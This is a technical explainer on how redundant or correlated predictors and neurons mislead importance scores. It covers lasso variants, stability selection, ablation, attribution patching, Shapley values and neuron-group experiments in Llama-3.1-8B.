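The elastic net treats correlated predictors more evenly. Zou and Hastie prove that if two predictors have nonzero coefficients of the same sign, the gap between the coefficients is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the predictors. Raising the correlation from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers this limit by a factor of ten. The theorem doesn't guarantee that correlated predictors enter the model together, although exact copies always do.

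Zou and Hastie wanted a method for gene data that would discard irrelevant genes and automatically include a whole group once it had selected one member. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, criticise the elastic net for this behaviour because it produces large, hard-to-interpret models full of redundant predictors. The disagreement comes from different aims, since the other four gauges are unnecessary in a compact model but belong on a list of every gauge that could do the job.

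### When the groups are wrong

The group lasso kept all five gauges because the analyst had put them in one group. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) points out that the method becomes the ordinary lasso if every group has one member, and it can then keep one gauge and drop the others. Larger groups that still separate correlated gauges cause a milder form of this problem.

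Suppose gauges 1 to 3 form one group and gauges 4 and 5 another, with coefficient totals s₁ and s₂. Within each group the coefficients are equal, so the two penalties are λs₁ and λs₂, and their sum again depends only on s₁ + s₂. The overall total is still 0.80, but its division between the groups is arbitrary. One solution gives 0.27 to each of the first three gauges and zero to the other two. Without the square-root weights, the penalties would be λs₁/√3 and λs₂/√2. The larger group would then have a smaller penalty for the same total, so it would always receive the whole total.

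Whether the group lasso selects a gauge can also depend on which other predictors are in its group. Suppose gauges 1 to 4 form one group, and gauge 5 is in another with three irrelevant predictors. Both groups have four members, so both have a weight of √4 = 2. Dividing the coefficient equally among gauges 1 to 4 halves the length of the coefficient vector, which cancels the weight and leaves a penalty of λ per unit of total coefficient. In the second group, only gauge 5 can contribute, so the penalty is 2λ per unit. The group lasso therefore drops the second group, including gauge 5.

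The group lasso makes the opposite error when the gauges' group includes an irrelevant predictor. That predictor gets a nonzero coefficient if it correlates even slightly, by chance, with the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, and in real data it almost always does. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* therefore combines the group penalty with the lasso's. The combined method can keep the five gauges and set the irrelevant predictor's coefficient to zero if the chance correlation is too weak to overcome the lasso penalty. However, it can't add a gauge that the analyst assigned to another group.

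Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, derive how much correct groups are worth. With n observations and leaving out constants, their limits on the squared error of the coefficients are

(K + g ln M)/n for the group lasso and (t ln p)/n for the lasso.

There are p predictors in M groups, and t of them have nonzero true coefficients. These t predictors lie in g groups, which have K members in total. In one of their simulations, 512 predictors form 128 groups of four, and the 64 relevant predictors exactly fill 16 groups. The numerators are about 142 for the group lasso and 399 for the lasso. If the same 64 predictors were spread over 64 groups, one in each, the group lasso's numerator would rise to about 567 and the lasso's would stay the same.

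The comparison is rough because the formulas omit constants, but Huang and Zhang prove that badly matched groups can make the group lasso worse than the lasso, which they call a fundamental drawback of the method. They also find that it can perform poorly when groups differ in size and the signal is in the small ones. The predictors in this simulation were independent, so the benefit comes from knowing which coefficients are zero together and doesn't require correlation. Grouping correlated predictors won't produce this benefit unless they are also relevant or irrelevant together.

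Grouping predictors by correlation can therefore go wrong. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, distinguish predictors that can replace one another from those correlated only in the data at hand. If the agronomist sampled wet fields in an acidic region and dry fields elsewhere, acidity would correlate with all five gauges without measuring rainfall. Neither the group lasso nor the elastic net can tell these cases apart. Liu and Zhang divide the observations into clusters and run the lasso separately in each. If the lasso repeatedly selects two correlated predictors together, they conclude that each contains information of its own and keep both. When predictors can replace one another, the method aims to keep only one or a few, so it too selects representatives.

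### Stability selection and split votes

Since the lasso's choice among near-copies is unstable, one might use stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the predictors it selects most often. If the lasso picks one of the five gauges each time, more or less at random, each gauge appears in about 20 per cent of the runs. With a threshold of 80 per cent, all five fail, while acidity passes because it has no near-copies. Statisticians call this dilution of selection rates vote splitting.

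Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove in a simple case that correlated predictors can lower each other's selection rates in the lasso. The outcome depends on an unobserved variable Z and, slightly less strongly, on an observed predictor X₃. The analyst also sees two noisy measurements of Z. As the sample grows and the measurement noise shrinks at a suitable rate, the first two predictors to enter the lasso are one of the measurements, with either equally likely, and X₃. The selection rate therefore approaches one half for each measurement and 1 for X₃, although either measurement alone predicts the outcome better than X₃ does. The theorem covers only a narrow range in which Z is slightly more important than X₃.

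Their simulation shows the effect under less restrictive conditions. It had 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which ten were measurements of Z, ten were weaker but independent signals, and 80 had no effect. In the example they display, the measurements of Z were selected less often than many of the weak signals. Over 1,000 runs, stability selection usually predicted worse than the plain lasso. Its selections were nevertheless the most consistent at most model sizes, because it consistently left out the measurements of Z, the most important variable.

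Faletto and Bien address this problem by counting votes for clusters of predictors. A cluster gets one vote from each run in which the lasso selects at least one of its members, so the five gauges together would score close to 100 per cent. The method then uses a weighted average of the members as a single predictor. The weights can be equal, proportional to each member's selection rate, or zero for all but the member with the highest rate.

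Averaging can improve predictions considerably when the gauges are noisy. If the noise in each gauge has a quarter of the variance of true rainfall, the best prediction from one gauge leaves 20 per cent of the variance in rainfall unexplained, but the average of five leaves less than 5 per cent. Faletto and Bien show that the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each measurement's noise. In their simulations, averaging predicted better and was more stable than keeping only the top member.

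Faletto and Bien also tested the method on 1,058 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, predicting flowering time from 1,000 genetic variants. Here they had to estimate the clusters, so they put two variants in the same cluster whenever a chain of correlations of at least 0.5 connected them. Weighting by selection rate gave the best predictions. It often gave some cluster members a weight of zero, which they see as a way to remove irrelevant variants from clusters that are too large. But a zero weight doesn't prove that a variant is irrelevant, since the lasso may always select a correlated variant that predicts slightly better.

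### Finding the members without known groups

Cluster stability selection requires the clusters to be defined before it can count how often each one is selected. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) avoids this by first transforming the predictors into uncorrelated columns, and argues that this makes selection more stable in Faletto and Bien's example. But at least some of the new columns are mixtures of the original predictors, so selecting one doesn't directly identify which predictors can replace one another.

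In *Correlated Feature Selection with Extended Exclusive Group Lasso* (2020), Sun, Chain and colleagues set out to find every relevant predictor. They first show why weakening the lasso's penalty isn't enough. They simulated 50 relevant predictors in two correlated blocks of 25 and lowered the penalty until the lasso selected all 50. The share of irrelevant predictors selected along with them grew as the correlation got stronger.

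Their alternative, the exclusive group lasso, adds up the absolute coefficients within each group, squares each sum and penalises the total of the squares. If two identical gauges are in the same group, the penalty is λ(b₁ + b₂)², which doesn't determine how they split the weight, as in the lasso. If they are in different groups, the penalty is λ(b₁² + b₂²), which is smallest when they split the weight equally. Predictors compete within groups, so substitutes should be in different groups, whereas the group lasso requires them to be in the same group.

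Nobody knows the right grouping in advance, so Sun and colleagues assign the predictors to groups at random many times and combine the results with stability selection. Two gauges that share a group in one round will often be in different groups in the next. In their simulations, a relevant predictor was more likely to be selected when no other relevant predictor shared its group. But if every predictor had its own group, the penalty would be just a sum of squared coefficients and would no longer exclude any predictors, so the groups also have to be large enough for the penalty to exclude irrelevant ones.

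Zhang and colleagues count votes using the space spanned by the selected predictors, which contains every prediction those predictors can make by linear combination. A predictor's stability is the degree to which its own column lies in the spaces selected across the subsamples. If a run selects gauge 3, gauge 1 also gets almost a full vote because the two gauges' readings are nearly the same. The method doesn't require groups to be defined beforehand.

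In one simulated example with a stability threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no predictors and had a prediction error of 17.38. The version with clusters selected 8 predictors and had an error of 9.20. Zhang and colleagues' method selected 12 and had an error of 0.32.

It also returns several models instead of one. Zhang and colleagues describe four genes linked to breast cancer prognosis that form two highly correlated pairs, H3F3A with EIF5B (correlation 0.974) and IL1RN with IAPP (0.994). Putting all four into one model would be redundant, so they propose reporting four models, each with one gene from each pair. Comparing the models shows which genes can replace one another. They prove that when predictors form highly correlated clusters, and under certain assumptions about the underlying selection method, their method finds every combination of one predictor from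 each relevant cluster and includes none from irrelevant clusters.

This comes closer to membership recovery than a single sparse model can, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five gauges and three interchangeable acidity sensors give 15 models, and ten groups of five would give nearly ten million.

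## When scores for single units go wrong in a trained network

The rain gauges' scores came from a fitting procedure, whereas scores from ablation, patching and gradients depend on the function that the later layers compute from the units. A few functions small enough to solve by hand show when these scores mislead.

Suppose three units, a, b and c, each have an activation of 1, and ablation or a corrupted input would set them to 0. An additive output is their sum, a + b + c. An either-or output is min(1, a + b + c), which is at its maximum if at least one unit is active. An all-required output is the product a × b × c, which is 0 if any unit is 0.

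| Score | Additive | Either-or | All-required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit ablated alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each unit denoised alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, each unit | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, each unit | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three ablated together | 3 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers describe a single input, so they do not depend on how strongly the three units are correlated across inputs.

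With the additive output, every method gives each unit a third of the joint effect, so the scores are only diluted. With the either-or output, masking is complete, because ablating one unit leaves a sum of 2, still above the ceiling of 1. With the all-required output, ablation overstates the units' importance. Removing any unit removes the whole output, so the three ablation scores add up to 3, although the whole output is only 1.

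Denoising reverses these two errors, as it did for the OR and AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the same asymmetry. Using both methods therefore tells the cases apart. A unit that scores 0 when ablated and 1 when denoised can be replaced by other units, while one that scores 1 when ablated and 0 when denoised works only together with other units. Removing the behaviour requires ablating all three units of the either-or output but only one of the all-required output.

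Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described the either-or case in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. In their small example network, two inputs are both 1, and changing either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero. They called this saturation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relates it to an old puzzle about causes that philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller concludes that single ablations systematically miss such causes in networks.

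Masking can also be partial. If the output levelled off at 2.5 instead of 1, ablating one unit would lower it from 2.5 to 2. The three scores would add up to 1.5, but ablating all three units together would lower the output by 2.5. Mueller expects units with a shared effect to usually add in this measurable way, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown full, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

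### More accurate gradients

In the table, gradient times activation always equals the ablation score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives an example where the two differ. The output equals a hidden unit's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations. If the unit's activation is 2, ablating it lowers the output by 1, but the gradient there is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero.

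Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this kind of error. If patching changes an activation by δ, the true effect differs from the gradient estimate by

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Take an output of a² with a = 1. Its gradient is 2, so the estimated effect of ablating a is −2, while the true effect is −1. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and makes the estimate exact.

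The correction needs one extra backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and recompute the derivatives at each, which also helps with flat regions. For the hidden unit at 2, five equal steps down to 0 start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The gradient is 0 at the first three and 1 at the last two, so the estimated loss is 0.8, close to the true 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

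They also traced the error to how the layers after the unit respond to the change. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times as large. A correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

But these corrections only bring the gradient estimate closer to the result of ablating one unit. With the either-or output, that result is 0, so even a perfect correction would give 0.

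The missing information is in the cross terms, which describe how the effect of one unit depends on another. For the all-required output, the gradients give a predicted change of −3 when all three units are ablated. The cross terms for the three pairs add +3 and the term for the triple adds −1, so the true change is −1. Correcting for single units changes nothing, because the product is linear in each factor and each unit's own second derivative is therefore zero. Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out on purpose. These terms don't affect a ranking of units patched one at a time, and computing them all would take a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of units.

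### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients look at more than the network's current state. The method raises all the activations together from the baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by each unit's change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here x holds the actual activations, x′ the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way between them. For the either-or output the sum of the activations is 3α. The gradient is therefore 1 until α reaches 1/3 and 0 from then on, which averages to 1/3. For the all-required output the gradient with respect to each unit is α², and that also averages to 1/3. (*How Important Is a Neuron?* scales the network's input instead of the hidden activations and follows how each hidden unit moves, which can give different numbers.)

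Shapley values give each unit the same third. They average what a unit adds when the units are switched on one at a time, in every possible order. With the either-or output, the first unit in the order adds 1 and the other two add nothing. With the all-required output, the last unit adds everything. Each unit is first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so its average is a third of the total in both cases.

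Both methods divide exactly the total effect among the units, so their scores can't all be zero when the group matters. The group's importance is diluted across its units rather than masked. However, substitutes and partners both get 1/3, so the scores don't distinguish them, although single ablations and denoising do so immediately.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores when activations are unequal. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example of min(a, b) with a = 5 and b = 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to b, because b is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both units are on. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which doesn't follow from their formula.) Shrikumar and colleagues object to assigning everything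 to the smaller input, as their own simpler rule does, because it hides that both inputs are relevant.

### What symmetry implies for copies

The Shapley value gives copies equal shares because of one of its defining axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states that two players who add the same amount to every possible coalition must receive the same credit. Exact substitutes meet this condition, and the credits must add up to the total, so m substitutes that jointly contribute 1 get 1/m each.

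Suppose any one of five substitute units is enough to add 1 to the result, with no further gain from the others, and an independent unit adds 0.5. The independent unit has a Shapley value of 0.5 and each substitute has 0.2, so the independent unit outranks each substitute, just as soil acidity outranked the gauges.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose dropping the symmetry axiom and giving some orders more weight than others, for example by requiring known causes to come before their effects. In a neural network that predicted income from census records, sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest score once age, sex, native country and race had to precede the other predictors, because sex already carried information about marital status, occupation and working hours. They also note that the asymmetric version can give a sparser explanation when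 predictors are redundant. If one of the three either-or units always comes first, it gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. This detects the group but keeps only one of its units, as the lasso does, except that the analyst chooses which one.

Two neurons with identical outgoing weights can get different scores when the baseline for each is its mean activation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) discusses the same effect in the function X₁ + X₂, where each variable is independently 1 or 2. If X₁ equals 2 half the time and X₂ equals 2 nine times in ten, then on an input where both are 2, X₁ gets a score of 0.5 and X₂ gets 0.1. The paper defends this result because X₁ is further from its average and so accounts for more of the difference between the output and its average.

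*Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no clear reason to expect importance scores to add up when predictors interact. If an output requires all three units, giving each a third of the credit does not describe the effect of intervening on any one unit.

### Units in sequence

The three units in the examples so far act in parallel. Units in different layers can also affect one another, and then scores for single units can be wrong even if every step is linear.

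Suppose a core unit has an activation of 1 and adds it to the output. A later unit takes the core unit's activation as input and adds −0.7 times that value to the output, so the output is 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the core unit and lets the rest of the network run, the later unit's contribution also becomes 0 and the output falls by 0.3. If the experimenter instead holds the later unit's contribution at −0.7 during the ablation, the output falls by 1.

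| | Core ablated | Later unit ablated | Sum | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later unit responds | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Later unit frozen | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The later unit's score is negative because removing it raises the output. Only the frozen scores add up to the joint effect. Both scores for the core are correct, since removing the core lowers the output by 0.3 and the core itself writes 1 to the output. Path patching measures the direct amount, 1, by letting a patch affect only one chosen target. Gradients that pass through the later unit give 0.3, and a second-order correction would not change that because everything here is linear.

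Shapley values depend on the same choice. If the later unit responds, it adds nothing when the core is off and −0.7 when the core is on, so the values are 0.65 for the core and −0.35 for the later unit. Frye and colleagues' rule of adding causes before their effects gives 1 and −0.7, the same as the frozen scores.

The figure of 0.7 comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who cite a measurement in which later components made up for about that share of a lost contribution. If the original contribution is X, 0.3X remains, which they find somewhat reassuring because it is usually large enough to notice. But a score of 0.3X can still rank a unit below an independent one that contributes half as much as the core.

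A true backup differs from a unit that always subtracts, because ablating the backup alone changes nothing. In Mueller's version of the puzzle, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, so removing Suzy's rock doesn't save the bottle. But compensation in a network is often incomplete, so a first round of ablations can find the main unit. A second round, with that unit ablated, can then reveal the backup. Mueller considers this easier than finding units that act simultaneously, where there may be no obvious unit to remove first.

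### Where correlation does enter

Researchers usually average scores over many inputs, and this averaging can make correlation matter even in a fixed network. Suppose two units each have a value of 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The table shows the average effect of ablating one of them.

| Output | Always active together | Independent | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
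| Either-or | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Correlation makes no difference when the output is the sum, but with the either-or output it determines how often the other unit can substitute for the ablated one. The average effect of ablating both units is 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in the three columns, so masking is complete when the units are always active together and absent when they are never active together.

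The choice of test inputs can therefore create or remove masking. In Mueller's example, a component that predicts country names receives signals from two neurons, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms. Both may always be active on a narrow set of questions. A more varied set would include questions that activate only one of them, which would reveal its effect. Mueller also recommends injecting a high activation into a unit on inputs where it is normally inactive. Like denoising, this can reveal a substitute that single ablations miss.

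Correlation also matters during training, because training determines which units exist. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looked for near-duplicate latents in sparse autoencoders. It counted two latents as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The near-duplicates were concentrated among the dominant latents. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

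Two latents aren't substitutes just because their directions are similar. A sparse autoencoder adds up its latents, so if two near-duplicates are active together, each supplies part of the sum. Ablating one removes only its part, which is dilution unless a later layer saturates.

The same paper describes how an autoencoder can split one concept, such as colour, into several latents, each of which activates only when some unrelated context, such as gendered language, is also present. These latents may rarely be active on the same input. Each latent's average score over all texts about colour is small, because it is active on only a few of them. So a concept's importance can be spread across latents whose activations are not positively correlated, and a search for correlated pairs would not find them.

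### Replacement values that break a pattern

Ablating one of two correlated units can put the network in a state that no input produces. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, which are always equal, and a later unit subtracts |a − b| from the output. On real inputs, it subtracts 0. If both activations are 1 and an experimenter sets one to 0, the output falls by 1. Setting both to 0 has no effect. In this case, correlation makes each neuron's individual score higher than the pair's joint score.

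Other replacement values don't necessarily help. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons, a and b, lie on a circle around zero. The mean of the pair is the centre of the circle, which never occurs. If the circle has radius 1 and a later unit computes a² + b², the result is always 1. Replacing a with its mean, 0, leaves b², which averages 0.5 over the circle. The two neurons are not linearly correlated, but each still restricts the values the other can take.

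Mueller considers setting values to zero more acceptable for sparse-autoencoder latents, which are already zero on most inputs. But if two latents always occur together, zeroing only one can create a combination that the network doesn't normally produce. Patching in a value from another input has the same problem when the experimenter patches only one of the two equal neurons, since the other keeps its old value. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data, where combining two records can produce a husband who has never married.

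One remedy is the observational Shapley value, but it can credit predictors that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso model on diabetes data with ten predictors. The model used only three of them, but the other seven still got some credit.

When activations are continuous, each unit's exact value may occur on only one recorded input. Knowing that value then identifies the input, so whichever unit comes first in an order receives all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every unit gets an equal share, whatever the network does with it. Analysts can group nearby values, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with the width of the groups and saw no clear way to choose the width.

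Correlation enters most directly when researchers fit a second model to recorded activations, which brings back the problem with the gauges.

### Scores designed for redundancy

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, change how the Shapley value summarises a unit's contributions. For a unit j and a set S of other units that are already on, the contribution is

VI_j(S) = V(S with j added) − V(S),

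where V is the value of a set, such as the average output when only that set is active. Where the Shapley value averages these contributions, MinShap takes the smallest.

Zheng and Raskutti compare Shapley values with minimum contributions in a chain of three predictors. Apart from noise, X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃. X₃ then determines the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, because X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. MinShap therefore selects only X₃.

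The method relies on null monotonicity, which means that if a unit adds nothing to a set S, it also adds nothing to any larger set containing S. A unit's minimum is then zero exactly when the unit is redundant when all the others are present.

For the additive output, each unit has a MinShap score of 1. For the either-or output, the condition holds and each unit scores 0, so MinShap marks all three as redundant. Any one of them can be removed safely, but removing all three would destroy the output. In the earlier example with five substitutes and an independent unit worth 0.5, MinShap would keep the independent unit and drop the more important group. Zheng and Raskutti's definition of the set to keep assumes that there is only one smallest sufficient set, but with exact copies there are several.

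The output that requires all three units violates the condition. Each unit adds nothing on its own but adds 1 when the other two are on, so its MinShap score is 0 even though the output requires it. The later unit with a weight of −0.7 also violates the condition, because it adds nothing until the core is active.

In ordinary statistics, Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from causal assumptions. For networks, they must assume that units act in a roughly additive or modular way. They consider this assumption natural for sparse autoencoders, but warn that it could fail under strong redundancy or interactions, or if the network reorganises itself after an ablation. They tested on simulated and standard statistical data and leave large networks to future work.

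The either-or and all-required outputs both produce a positive Shapley value and a MinShap score of zero. That pattern might suggest redundancy, but single ablations are still needed to tell the two cases apart.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a related score for passages in a prompt. It measures how much information each passage adds about the next word when the rest of the prompt is known. They compare the problem to asking several people for directions, and write that if B repeats A's advice, the explanation should mainly credit A. Their formula instead gives two exact copies a score of zero each, as they prove, because each is fully predictable from the other. The score is useful for detecting replaceable passages, but it masks the content of any passage that occurs twice.

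### Effects that grow with the square

A perfectly diluted group can look masked when the scale is probability, and accuracy can exaggerate this further.

In the earlier example, five neurons each add 1 to a logit difference of 5. Ablating any four leaves the right answer ahead, so each neuron's individual accuracy loss is zero, and accuracy falls only when all five are ablated. Amjad and colleagues reported that in networks with many more neurons than they need, ablating single neurons often had a negligible effect on classification, and cumulative ablation often did more damage than the sum of the single effects. Neurons that substitute for each other would explain this, but so would neurons whose effects simply add up, if only the whole group's combined effect is large enough to change the answer.

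KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over possible answers has moved from the original, and is zero only if the two are the same. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends it as a metric. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, it helps when some components lower performance, because it counts changes that improve performance as well as changes that worsen it.

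Since KL divergence can't be negative, the intact network is at its minimum, and the slope there is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that all gradient scores vanish as a result. Near a smooth minimum, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the shift. For a model choosing between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change ε in the logit difference gives

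KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ε².

If m units each shift the logit difference by ε and their shifts add, the joint shift is mε and the joint divergence is about m² times that of one unit. The single-unit divergences sum to only m times that of one unit. The group therefore looks about m times as important as the sum of its members' scores, even though the units' effects on the logits are additive.

Suppose the logit difference is 1, so the right answer has a probability of 73 per cent, and each of six units contributes 0.1 to that difference. Ablating one unit gives a divergence of 0.0010, so the six scores add up to 0.0060. Ablating all six together gives 0.0384, about 6.4 times that sum. In Zhang and Wang's terms, the units' own second-order terms make up 6 parts of the approximate total of 36, and the cross terms between units make up the other 30.

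Taking square roots removes most of the effect in this example. The root of the joint divergence is 0.196, and the six single-unit roots sum to 0.190. But this check assumes all the units push the same answers in the same direction. If each unit shifts a different set of words, the divergences themselves roughly add. If the shifts oppose one another, the joint divergence can be smaller than any single one. The logit difference avoids this ambiguity when the task has a clear right and wrong answer.

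## Experiments that remove every subset of a small neuron group

If a group has only a few neurons, an experimenter can remove every possible combination and compare the joint effects with the single ones. Six neurons have 64 subsets and twelve have 4,096. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues removed pairs of neurons from a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. Two papers from November 2026 test every subset of small groups in language models. One reports a group in which no single neuron seems to matter, and the other reports joint effects close to the sum of the single effects. Much of the difference may come from how they measure an effect.

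### Groups from ten million prompts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand which behaviours to explain. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation at the last position by the gradient of the log probability of the model's most probable next word, then taking the absolute value. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers, or 150 out of about 430,000.

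Shilov and colleagues then drew a graph linking pairs of neurons that appear together on these lists far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They used a community-detection algorithm to divide the graph into groups with many strong links inside them and few between them. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They left out 17 neurons they call "always on", which made the lists on more than a fifth of all prompts.

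The graph partly protects against vote splitting. Suppose twenty neurons in one layer perform the same function on 10,000 of the prompts, and a random five of them score highest each time. Each neuron then makes the list on only a quarter of those prompts. Any two still appear together about 526 times, when by chance they would appear together less than once in ten million prompts, so the graph links all twenty. But if the same five always score slightly higher than the rest, the other fifteen never enter the graph. Likewise, the trees without randomness used the slightly better rain gauge for every split.

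Neurons that often appear together don't necessarily work together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting activations to zero. They applied three tests within some or all of the layers that a group spans:

- Removing the group must change the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7 from the original.
- Removing all the neurons in those layers except the always-on ones must also give at least 0.7. Otherwise the layers would hardly matter, and keeping the group would prove nothing.
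- Removing all the neurons in those layers except the group and the always-on ones must leave the prediction nearly intact, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

If a model was certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to about 50 per cent, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82 per cent.

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of the prompts. This coverage falls to 8.7 per cent if a single group has to account for four or more layers, and to 3.3 per cent for twelve or more. Groups of at most 16 neurons cover 6.7 per cent. Many groups have a narrow function, such as completing a common phrase or suppressing one particular word. Grammar groups make up only 2.9 per cent of those that a language model classified, but they account for 15.3 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups cover.

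In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues compared the groups with shuffled ones, made by randomly swapping neurons between groups within each layer. The real groups covered 9.94 per cent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91 per cent, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. Shuffling doesn't remove neurons strong enough to pass the tests almost alone, which may explain why the shuffled groups covered any prompts.

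### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. When Shilov and colleagues zeroed six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, the top prediction became "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an" because it begins with a consonant sound.

They tried this on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Keeping the six plus four always-on neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053. On a few prompts, removing the six did not hurt the prediction. For instance, "To give you an" still led to "example", presumably because other parts of the model encode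 the phrase.

Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed. They removed every neuron in the six layers except the group and the always-on neurons, and tested each of the group's 64 subsets. With all six neurons present, the mean divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

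The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself. Keeping only this neuron lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing only this neuron makes almost no difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it, and keeping just those two lowers the divergence to about 0.2.

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons make unequal but partly substitutable contributions. Measured by KL divergence, the neurons mask each other's importance. The increases from removing each of the six neurons alone sum to at most about 0.06, while removing all six together raises the divergence by 4.5. The joint effect was similar on the 8,000 unselected prompts, which suggests that choosing prompts on which the group passes did not exaggerate it much.

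The results are quite different for a group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, that copies names from earlier in the text. In one prompt, the text mentions a file called "Delta.exe" and the model must later repeat "Delta". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, more than removing all six "an" neurons does. Any single-unit score based on ablation would find this neuron but might miss the other six. This removal alone doesn't show whether the neuron produces nearly all of the effect or whether the other six have no effect without it.

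### Substitutes, or votes that add up?

The "an" neurons may look like substitutes because of the scale used to measure the effect. Near zero, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so removing six equal neurons together would have about 6 times the summed effect of removing each one alone. That isn't enough to explain the result, because here the joint effect is at least 75 times the sum. A much larger gap can arise when probabilities level off, which is also what made the diluted group of five neurons look masked.

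Suppose each neuron adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the next word begins with a vowel, regardless of what the other neurons do. Without the six neurons, the log-odds are −4.5. The layer-14 neuron adds 4.6, the layer-5 neuron 4.2, the layer-12 neuron 2.2, and the remaining three add 2.5 between them. With all six, the log-odds are 9.0 and the probability of a vowel is 99.99 per cent. Removing the layer-14 neuron lowers the log-odds to 4.4, but the probability is still 98.8 per cent. Removing the layer-5 neuron as well lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the probability to 55 per cent.

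If the original model was almost certain of a vowel, the divergence is roughly the negative natural logarithm of this probability, plus the 0.06 that remains even with all six neurons present. The table compares these values with the measured ones.

| Neurons kept | Measured divergence | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
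| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

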